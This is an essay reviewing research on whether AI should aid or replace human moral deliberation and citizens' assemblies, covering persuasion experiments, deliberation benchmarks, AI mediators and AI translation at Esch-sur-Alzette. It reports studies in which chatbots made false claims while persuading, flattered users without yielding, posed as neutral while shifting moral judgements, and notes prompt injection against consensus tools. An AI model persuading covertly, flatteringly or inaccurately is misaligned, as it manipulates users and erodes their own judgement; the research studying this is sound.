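The essay suggests assessing an AI's philosophical aptitude with surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed benchmarks. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is valid, whether it misrepresents an opponent and whether a counterexample works. But handing reflection to AI would do the most good where the AI had seen something that people had missed, and the philosophers assessing it would be among those people. A philosopher who found no flaw in an argument for a repellent conclusion could not tell whether the AI had made a discovery or a subtle mistake. Patients who cannot judge a surgeon's technique can at least check how many of her patients survived, but there is no similar record of correct answers about what people owe to wild animals.

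People would also need to know whether the AI had found objective values or only values it favoured. Bentham's Bulldog says that once we have some assurance of the AI's aptitude, "we ask the AI". Asking it is reasonable if the aptitude tests were good, but its answer cannot make up for weak tests.

Other AI systems could help with the checking. Tessler and colleagues face a smaller version of the same problem, since a summary of 1,000 opinions is already hard to check. They suggest having a model criticise the output, or breaking the task into parts small enough for a person to check. People could divide a moral argument in the same way, though some premises would rest on conflicting intuitions that further division couldn't settle. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading AI systems from different companies to agree on a plan. Their agreement would be weaker evidence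 if the companies had trained them on much the same texts.

People probably could not check all the conditions without AI, but they could avoid relying on the system under examination. They would need examiners whose moral views had not been shaped by that system. If philosophers had spent the previous ten years developing their ideas with it, their approval would partly reflect its influence. So even supporters of handover have a reason to keep some deliberation free of AI, as a control group.

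Revel and Pénigaud also see a political difficulty. People normally give experts authority conditionally and can withdraw it. But if they believe that an adviser is superintelligent, no one will seem qualified to resist its judgement, and they will defer to it blindly. Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible through a legal process resembling a constitutional convention, but people would still have to recognise when to use it.

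### Whether the argument needs moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing reflection to AI whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, the AI should find and follow them. If there are none, it should work out what people would believe after ideal reflection and act on a compromise between their views.

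Population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off, shows the difference. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 10, creating a billion people with a welfare of 5 each is a gain of 5 billion to a totalist and a loss of 5 billion to a critical-level theorist. If either theory is right, a future built on the other could be a disaster.

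If neither is right, the essay proposes that the AI act as a parliament of moral theories would, with each theory's seats proportional to the number of people who would accept it after reflection. In its example, totalists get 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists 20%, and people with a person-affecting view 30%. Many in this last group see no moral reason to create extra happy people.

Some of the case for handover holds even if moral realism is false. Speed and non-moral intelligence would still be useful, and a person who ignores animals can still fail by her own standards. But without realism, moral error would mean departing from what people would think after ideal reflection, and someone has to decide what makes reflection ideal. The result may depend on how long people reflect, whom they talk to and what they read. One version might give totalists half the seats and another a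 fifth, and there would be no moral fact to determine which was correct. The comparison with Carlsen would also be weaker, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

A compromise that an AI calculates may also lack something people value in one they made themselves. Aoyama thinks better information can settle whether school lunches have got worse, but not how much freedom to trade for safety. He writes that such conflicts must be "negotiated, again and again, by the people who live inside them", and he thinks the outcome is an agreement only if those people own it.

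The AI's allocation of seats would also be a prediction about what people would conclude, and the most direct test would be to let some of them reflect for a long time. MacAskill's version of the long reflection, in which AI may argue but humans judge, would provide some of the evidence before anyone gave up control. After an early handover, people could still run the test but might no longer have the power to act on the result.

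## How far AI changes people's views, and whether the change is harmful

Keeping AI out of a deliberation protects the members only if AI would otherwise change their views noticeably and for the worse. Researchers have become good at measuring the size of the change, but it is harder to say when a change is bad. If a member learns from a chatbot that a reservoir would cost twice what she thought, she should reconsider, just as she should if an engineer had told her.

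### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how far AI changes people's views. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

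Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral outlook were less effective than the simple instruction to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point, so a chatbot doesn't need to know much about an assembly member to influence her.

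Assemblies already invite human advocates to speak, and a ban on AI would be hard to justify if those advocates were as persuasive as AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in a study of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, AI raised over three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

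The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An organiser worried about persuasion could therefore limit the length and speed of a chatbot's replies instead of banning it, though members would then get less information from it. The debaters were also typing to strangers. Nobody has shown that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a fellow member someone has talked with in person over four weekends.

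Chatbots can also change how people intend to vote. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do in studies. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

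### How long the change lasts

Most of the change fades. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

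For an assembly, the timing of the vote matters more than how quickly a chatbot's effect on opinions fades. If members consult a chatbot on Saturday night and vote on Sunday, the recommendations could reflect nearly all of the immediate effect. They will stay the same even though the members may drift back to their old opinions by the following summer. A long reflection is different because people would have years to recover from any one conversation. But they could also keep going back to the same chatbot during those years, and Hackenburg et al. (2026) list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

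Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, offer some evidence on whether repeated conversations with AI change people's views. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italians each had four conversations, a week apart, with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Participants' conviction mostly stayed near its starting level, and people who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion. But the title goes beyond the evidence, because the paper describes no comparison group without AI and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. The chat interface also offered them ready-made challenges to the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have made them more sceptical.

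### Persuasion and accuracy

If chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them information, their influence could be beneficial, provided the information is true. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the models were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

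The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. So a developer could, in principle, make a model more truthful without making it less persuasive. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes than those of early 2025. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

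Listeners were poor at spotting the errors. In 2026, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An organiser who asks members whether the chatbot was informative will therefore learn very little about whether it was right.

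It is hard to say whether this sort of persuasion is manipulation. A chatbot that gives reasons appears to engage a person's judgement, but the AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation of around 14 minutes. That is roughly one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to weigh the evidence. A member who gives in because the arguments seem so numerous has not really been reasoned with, even if every argument was sound. The researchers could not tell whether people responded to the number of claims or to the one or two that mattered to them.

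Errors can also favour one side. Nature Asia quotes a commentary on Lin's experiments in which Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies", even when the models are told to be truthful. This would harm an assembly more than random mistakes, which mislead members in different directions.

### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

Assembly members would ask an ordinary chatbot to explain something, and few would knowingly use one set up to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes spoken conversations in which people's opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model.

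Challenging the chatbot may not protect a member either. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it typically produced more statistics in support. When they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may give way more readily. But a chatbot that gives way to every objection is no better as a check, because it gives way whether or not the objection is right. Checking the claim in another source works in both cases.

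### Writing assistants

Unlike a chatbot that argues its case openly, writing software can influence people without making any argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. Those writers favoured that side more in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards it.

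Some of the same researchers then tested more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people and again found that writers' attitudes moved toward the assistant's. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes.

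The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments show what a biased tool can do but don't measure how biased ordinary ones are. The results still matter for designing a ban, because members asked to give up chatbots might not think of the software that finishes their sentences in an email, and an organiser who lends them laptops for drafting could introduce it by accident.

### Moral judgements

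Most of this research concerns people's views on policies, but advocates of a long reflection care more about values, which people might hold more firmly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is one of the few studies to test values directly. Its 53 participants, mostly of student age, were recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot ethics coach that posed as neutral then tried to make their harsh judgements milder and their mild ones harsher.

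The chatbot succeeded in shifting ratings in both directions. Where participants had first judged an act harshly, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where they had first judged it mildly, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for the acts in the control condition, where a different chatbot discussed something unrelated to morality. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they had not noticed that one was trying to change their views.

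Regression to the mean could explain part of this. Someone who gives an extreme rating one day will tend to give a more moderate one the next time, with or without a chatbot, and the coach always pushed towards the middle. The control acts would not reveal this tendency, because their average rating was already near the middle. The researchers say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But the sample was small, and participants' views on the right punishment changed much less consistently than their moral ratings. Judging a manager's favouritism is also very different from deciding how much people today owe to future generations. The study is a reason to doubt that values are immune to chatbots, but it provides little evidence of how far they would move.

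### Comparing chatbots with human deliberation

None of these experiments had a standard for judging whether people ended up with better views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using human deliberation as the standard. It relies on deliberative polls, a method Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

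Hewitt and colleagues took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered tax and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers then asked 4,088 other Americans for their views on 65 proposals from these polls, before and after talking to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed the proposals, with the model acting as a discussion partner, not an advocate. The rest talked to the model about travel.

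About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 on the general political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though some of that movement is because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Proposals that had gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support, on average, after the chatbot conversations, and the correlation was statistically significant for both sets of proposals. There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel.

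The researchers find this reassuring because people who disagree about tax can still agree on a fair way to think about it. If both a chatbot and balanced information and discussion with opponents make a carbon target more popular, the chatbot is probably not moving people to a view they would reject on reflection. This inference assumes that the polls changed minds mainly through good information and argument. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, accept that a model could still move people in the right direction for bad reasons, such as a faulty argument or a one-sided account. They do not want developers to train models to match the polls, and they treat a weak or negative match mainly as a warning.

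The match might also arise because a poll's briefing materials and language models both move people towards what educated opinion already holds. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and language models learn from large amounts of expert writing. This influence would be good on a factual question such as the cost of wind power, but less welcome in a long reflection, whose advocates suspect that educated opinion is badly wrong about some moral questions.

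Human deliberation brought people's views closer together in the polls on general political issues, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations it rose by about 0.1, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The researchers suspect sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test for it. A simpler possible explanation is that people in the polls met their opponents and the chatbot users did not. If so, members who consult a chatbot at home and then argue with one another on Saturday might still draw closer together.

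The benchmark also needs human deliberation that AI has not influenced. Three of the four polls took place before ChatGPT was in general use, and the fourth dates from 2023. These polls are going out of date. The researchers had to leave out immigration because the relevant facts had changed, and they call for a steady supply of new polls. But participants in a poll held today can ask a chatbot about the briefing materials. If enough of them do, a match between the poll and a chatbot will partly reflect agreement among chatbots. Supporters of AI in deliberation would therefore have to keep some groups free of it as a control, just as supporters of handover would.

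### Errors that do not average out

The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they influenced people, although participants found some more enjoyable and accurate than others. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this similarity encouraging, but it is also a risk for an assembly, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose 100 members each rate a proposed reservoir from 0 to 10, and each misses the rating she would give if fully informed. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3, they partly cancel, and the error of the group's average has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3. If a chatbot then moves every member 0.5 points in the same wrong direction, the average also moves by 0.5, because a shared error doesn't cancel. The typical error of the average rises to √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58, nearly twice what it was. Recruiting 10,000 members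 would cut the random part to 0.03 but leave the shared shift at 0.5.

A half-point shift can decide a vote. If members' ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred on 5, and everyone above 5 votes yes, the shift turns an even split into about 57% to 43%. A shift of this size is plausible, since models instructed to persuade had an effect equivalent to about one point on this scale immediately and 0.2 points after several months. Ordinary chatbots probably have less effect.

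The shift in the average would shrink to 0.2 if only 40 of the 100 members used AI and they did not persuade the others. It would also shrink if members used chatbots that leaned in different directions, but the six models were similar, so asking members to use different products might not achieve much. People sometimes follow a biased system even on trivial matters. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.

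The calculation assumes that the shift is an error. Members' own mistakes are rarely independent, since they read the same newspapers and briefing pack. If a local rumour had made them all half a point too hostile to the reservoir, a chatbot that moved everyone half a point the other way would correct a mistake that averaging could not. A shared influence makes a group's judgement depend heavily on the quality of one source. Individual participants can also bias the models that write consensus statements, as Gudiño, Contet and colleagues found in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025).

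### Alternatives to a ban

Organisers could tell members what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a trial on 60 British policy issues on which AI had previously been very persuasive. Disclosing that the chatbot meant to persuade reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on every issue, while a plain label did little. However, warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference to users of the slanted writing assistants, according to Particle.news. Organisers also can't disclose a bias that nobody knows about, such as one a chatbot picked up by accident in training.

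Training is another option. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had about half of 274 Americans play a game of around 15 minutes in which they acted as a language model going through its own training. The others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to give to charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or choose a certain hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower with people who had played the game. If it would otherwise have persuaded 50 people in 100, it would persuade about 37 after the game. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

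The game made people more resistant to the charity as well as to the scam. An assembly member with the same training might reject a correct explanation of the water budget along with a misleading one. It is unclear why the game worked, because people's own ratings of their AI literacy did not predict who would resist. Nobody lost real money, and the trial did not include political opinions. Organisers could offer such a game cheaply on the first morning, but it might not replace a ban.

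Organisers might instead rely on the companies that make the models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The five values in the version announced in October 2026, in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", include honesty and transparency, and human agency. Developers can act on such values through training. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive one made far more false claims. But developers can also use this control to direct their models' influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

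A published commitment is also hard for an assembly to check. The company may update the model between weekends, and members would notice only a slight change in tone. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest that developers report a DeliberationBench result with each new model. Since experiments on people are slow, they hope to screen models with simulated users and run a human trial only when the simulated results are unusual. Organisers would learn more from these results than from a statement of values, as long as the simulated users changed their minds for the same reasons as real ones.

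### An experiment on whole assemblies

There is still no comparison of real assemblies with and without AI. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole assemblies to each condition, because members influence one another. They would need at least three conditions: one in which members use no AI, one in which they can consult chatbots between sessions, and one in which they can put the same number of questions to human advisers. The third would separate the effect of AI from the effect of getting more answers. If the average ratings of similar assemblies typically differ by about half a point, detecting a half-point shift would take around 16 assemblies in each condition, or 48 in all. Running 48 assemblies would be expensive, but governments have already paid for many more than that.

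The researchers should assign different models to different assemblies in the second condition, to see whether the models all lean the same way. They should check the chatbots' claims, test what members know, and ask members to defend their votes without the chatbot. A survey a year later would show which changes had lasted. The case for exclusion would be strong if the chatbot assemblies shifted in the same direction, the assemblies with human advisers did not, and false or one-sided claims caused the difference. If both kinds of assembly shifted the same way and their members understood the issue equally well, a ban would do little to protect them.

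Some of the questions should have answers that will be known later, such as what a scheme will cost, so that the researchers can see which assemblies were right. For questions of value, members could instead read the best arguments their chatbot had left out, chosen by people who had not used it on that issue, and then say whether they still stood by their change of mind. The comparison would also depend on the first group of assemblies not using AI, which the researchers would need to check.

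## What a group loses by deliberating without AI

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence on what a group would lose under a ban has to come from tests of particular tools. Many of these tests compare a tool with nothing, or with a volunteer who had a few minutes to do the same job. An assembly that gave up AI would still have facilitators, experts and several weekends, so its loss depends on how well people could do the tool's job and how much they would cost.

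### Information

Chwalisz and colleagues note that assemblies' information packs are often long and text-heavy, so people with more time and education are more likely to read them. They also note that some experts are hard to follow.

Even a well-funded assembly can leave gaps in what its members know and discuss. In late 2025 the European Union brought together 150 randomly selected citizens to discuss fairness between generations. DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026) quotes a Portuguese member, Filipa, who sometimes felt that the group knew little about existing systems, such as official checks on how policies affect young people. Political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse, one of the panel's ten experts, was surprised at how little members discussed pensions and the retirement age. The designers had limited expert input so that citizens could set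 their own priorities. A chatbot could have quickly explained the official checks to Filipa, but an expert could have done the same if the organisers had given members more time with one.

In a test published on a University of Bath blog, Anna Mowbray found ChatGPT's briefings on assisted dying helpful. They covered a range of ethical and legal considerations in plain language, but they contained no case studies or personal testimony, and members often draw on stories when they deliberate. ChatGPT also cited many sources that did not exist. People who check AI's work make mistakes too, and Mowbray made one in her published example, where she writes that there is no UK government Net Zero Strategy. The government published one in October 2021.

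Mowbray gave no error rate, and she did not compare ChatGPT's briefings with ones written by staff or try either on assembly members. The version of ChatGPT she used is long out of date, and current systems can search for the documents they cite. The persuasion experiments produced error rates, but for models arguing for one side, which a briefing shouldn't do. None of this shows whether an AI-written briefing would contain more mistakes than a human one. To find out, researchers could have specialists mark both kinds without knowing who wrote them, then quiz people who had read the briefings.

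The loss may be greater for members' own questions, because experts run out of time to answer them. If members wrote 250 questions, an expert who spent three minutes on each would need more than 12 hours on stage. A human research desk could instead answer them in writing between weekends. At half an hour per answer, that would take 125 hours, or about three and a half weeks of one person's work. An AI system could draft all the answers overnight, though someone would still have to check them.

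Some information is easier to get from people than from AI. *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) describes how the assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette sent its draft recommendations to the city administration before the final vote. Officials explained what the city was already doing, what was feasible and which measures lay outside its powers. The members then decided for themselves what to change. It would have been hard to replace this step with a chatbot, because much of what a city's departments are planning is not on the internet.

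### Argument and common ground

The Habermas Machine is the best-tested tool for finding common ground. In its trials, participants had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, including the rankings and the round of criticism. The machine used two adapted copies of Chinchilla, a Google language model that is now very old, so a current model might write better statements.

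*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member to write group statements and promised that person a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members compared one statement from the AI with one from the human mediator, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

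This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The human mediators also had no round of criticism, which helped the machine. In three other sets of groups, members preferred its revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which one version of the machine saw the members' criticisms and another did not. Members ranked statements higher when they came from the version that had seen the criticisms. A human who could revise a draft might therefore catch up with the machine, but more slowly. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that human mediators needed several minutes for a task the machine did in seconds.

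The 2024 experiments also measured how divided groups were, by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. If 80% of members agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the group scores 60 points, and an even split scores zero. Groups became less divided after people used the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. Part of the change was a move towards the majority position, which can be a drawback if the minority was right. But after the round of criticism, the machine's statements gave minority views more weight than the minority's share of the group.

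We can learn little from these results about what an ordinary assembly would lose. The researchers ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly, with a representative sample of the UK population. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), it met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and dealt with nine questions. The Esch assembly spent five full days and two shorter sessions on one broad question about public space. Its members found common ground without a language model, though this took time and patience. They used what facilitators call consent voting, in which each member could support a recommendation, record a minor concern or raise a serious objection, so the result also showed where people had reservations.

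No independent team appears to have replicated the Habermas Machine experiments, and later projects have mostly changed the task. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that the machine saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save far more time, but the people represented would not deliberate at all.

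In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a live, divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) did not find similar gains in satisfaction or feeling heard. Groups of three worked on a charity allocation task with no facilitator or with one of two kinds of AI facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions, and the score for feeling heard was 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either kind.

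*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports a more favourable result. An AI facilitator that had learned its own instructions left participants feeling as heard as an "expert" one did, while using 29% fewer words. But the researchers asked participants in both studies how they felt about having an AI facilitator, which suggests that the "expert" was an AI system too. If so, the comparison can't show what a group would lose without AI. AI may help most when strangers are quarrelling online and least when a small group is already getting on well. Assembly members working in person with a trained facilitator are probably closer to the small group.

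### Self-understanding

There is little controlled evidence that AI helps people understand or revise their values. The experiment by Revel and her coauthors comes closest, but it mainly measured how well people argued afterwards. Participants reflected for seven minutes, either with a chatbot or by answering similar questions alone in writing. The chatbot groups scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, which means a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen group without the chatbot about 58% of the time.

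Another weakness was that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, served as the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it might have given higher grades to people who had picked up its way of framing an issue. The researchers checked its grades against those of another Google model and had people review 108 messages. Agreement was high, which makes a large bias less likely, although two models from one company could share the same one.

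Participants who had talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a better understanding of their reasoning. Their opinions shifted during the conversation with the chatbot, while other participants' opinions shifted during the group discussion. They may have done some of the group's work with the chatbot, leaving more time for harder disagreements. But they had also changed their minds before another person could question their reasons. The experiment did not test whether anyone ended up with a more accurate idea of what they valued.

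Writing alone improved only the best-prepared participants' contributions. Revel's team cites two older studies that suggest better substitutes for the chatbot. Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that people became less extreme when they had to explain, step by step, how a policy would work, instead of listing reasons for supporting it. In a 2003 study of citizens' juries, Goodin and Niemeyer found that members' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected individually than during the formal discussions. An assembly without AI could therefore gain something by scheduling quiet time and asking members to explain how policies would work.

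People could also ask one another the chatbot's questions. If 100 members sat at tables of about eight, a facilitator at each table could spend seven minutes with each person in just under an hour. Members could interview one another in pairs in 14 minutes, with no extra staff. Some would find it harder to admit ignorance to a neighbour than to a machine, and others would start arguing. But this approach takes so few resources that researchers should test it before concluding that reflection needs AI.

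### Seven languages in Esch-sur-Alzette

Humans did most of the interpreting at the Esch assembly, which had 40 members and seven languages. It is therefore a less clear case than it seems of people who would have been shut out if AI had been fully excluded. DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* reports that the assembly worked mainly in Luxembourgish, French and English, and also made room for Turkish, Arabic and Portuguese.

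DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes how interpreters from a local organisation that supports immigrant workers translated the plenary presentations live. One member's husband interpreted between French and Turkish for her. The facilitators had planned to mix languages at the small tables and have people translate for one another, but this slowed the conversation and made some members reluctant to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped the tables by language. Some members also used translation apps when they got stuck in a second or third language, though the apps could be slow.

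AI mainly carried results from one table to another. A phone in the middle of each table ran Dembrane, which transcribed the conversation without identifying the speakers. Members could pause the recording, and afterwards they worked with a facilitator to correct the software's analysis. Dembrane could then translate the corrected version for everyone else. One facilitator who spoke no French used it to follow the French-speaking tables. Anton and Thielen report that the facilitation team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process and structure documents and help with drafting, and DeepL for further translation. The team reviewed all the AI-assisted work, and the recommendations came primarily from members' own worksheets, cards and presentations.

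A full ban would therefore not have silenced the Turkish-speaking member, who relied on her husband. But it would have hurt anyone who depended on a translation app and made it harder for the tables to learn from one another. The organisers would have needed a note-taker at every table and people to translate the notes before the end of the day. No similar group worked without the software, so it is hard to say how much worse the assembly would have been. The people describing the software's benefits also had reasons to like it. DemocracyNext helped to design the assembly, Anton and Thielen's firm ran it, and a co-founder of Dembrane monitored the software during the sessions. The University of Luxembourg is responsible for an independent evaluation.

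Human interpreters can serve everyone in a group if someone pays for them. The EU panel worked in all 24 of the Union's official languages. The EU spends about €1.5 million on each panel, or €10,000 for each of its 150 members. An official told DemocracyNext that interpretation costs no more than other items such as travel and accommodation, so it should account for at most half of the total. Interpretation also limited how much members could mix. To keep it manageable, each small group kept the same dozen members throughout, with three or four languages between them, whereas assemblies in one language usually reshuffle their groups.

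Even this panel used machine translation. As groups in twelve rooms edited the same English text, software instantly translated it into four other languages, and interpreters covered the rest. The interpreters, who have jobs to protect, doubted that AI could soon replace them in conversation. But an Estonian interpreter recalled a system that had translated "foot and mouth disease" as "football and infantry", a mistake that someone would need to catch at an assembly on farming.

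A ban on AI translation could make an assembly less representative unless it came with a budget for interpreters. The cheapest alternative is to offer no language help. Verhasselt (2026), in *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly*, studied a Luxembourg assembly that did this, deliberating in the country's three official languages. In Esch, where over 8,000 of the 38,000 residents speak Portuguese, such a rule would exclude anyone who was comfortable only in Portuguese.

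Esch may soon be a good place to measure the difference. The mayor announced in December 2026 that the city wants to make the assembly permanent, and the council is due to consider rules for it on 20 January, according to Tageblatt's *Esch will die „Assemblée citoyenne“ dauerhaft etablieren* (2026). The organisers could use Dembrane on some days and human note-takers on others, then test how much members knew of what the other tables said.

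### People who stay away because of AI

An assembly that uses AI can also lose potential members, because people are free to turn down the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, examined this in a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people, representative of adults in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers described three of the six, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in taking part and how good the deliberation was likely to be.

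When humans did the task, 47.4% of people were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good deliberation fell from 56.9% with humans to 47.5% with AI. Average interest fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. People differ far more than that in how much they like the idea of an assembly.

Interest fell more among people who were more worried about AI's risks. The estimated drop was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. The drop was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear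 of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Familiarity with AI may not solve the problem. People who used AI more lost less interest, but the drop was only about 0.05 points smaller for each standard deviation of additional use. The respondents never tried an AI-run deliberation, and some might have liked it. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and often endorsed them. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that experiments that require or reward participation cannot detect people who would otherwise have stayed home.

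The city of Esch invited 10,000 residents to its assembly, and 551 registered for about 40 places. If the mention of AI reduced registrations by the same proportion as in the German survey, 551 would fall to about 465, which is still more than enough. But the assembly could end up with too few people who distrust AI, even if it matched the population on all six characteristics that Esch's organisers balanced: gender, age, nationality, education, neighbourhood and years lived in the city. This might hardly affect a discussion of parks, but it could bias the recommendations of an assembly on AI, like the one in Snohomish County.

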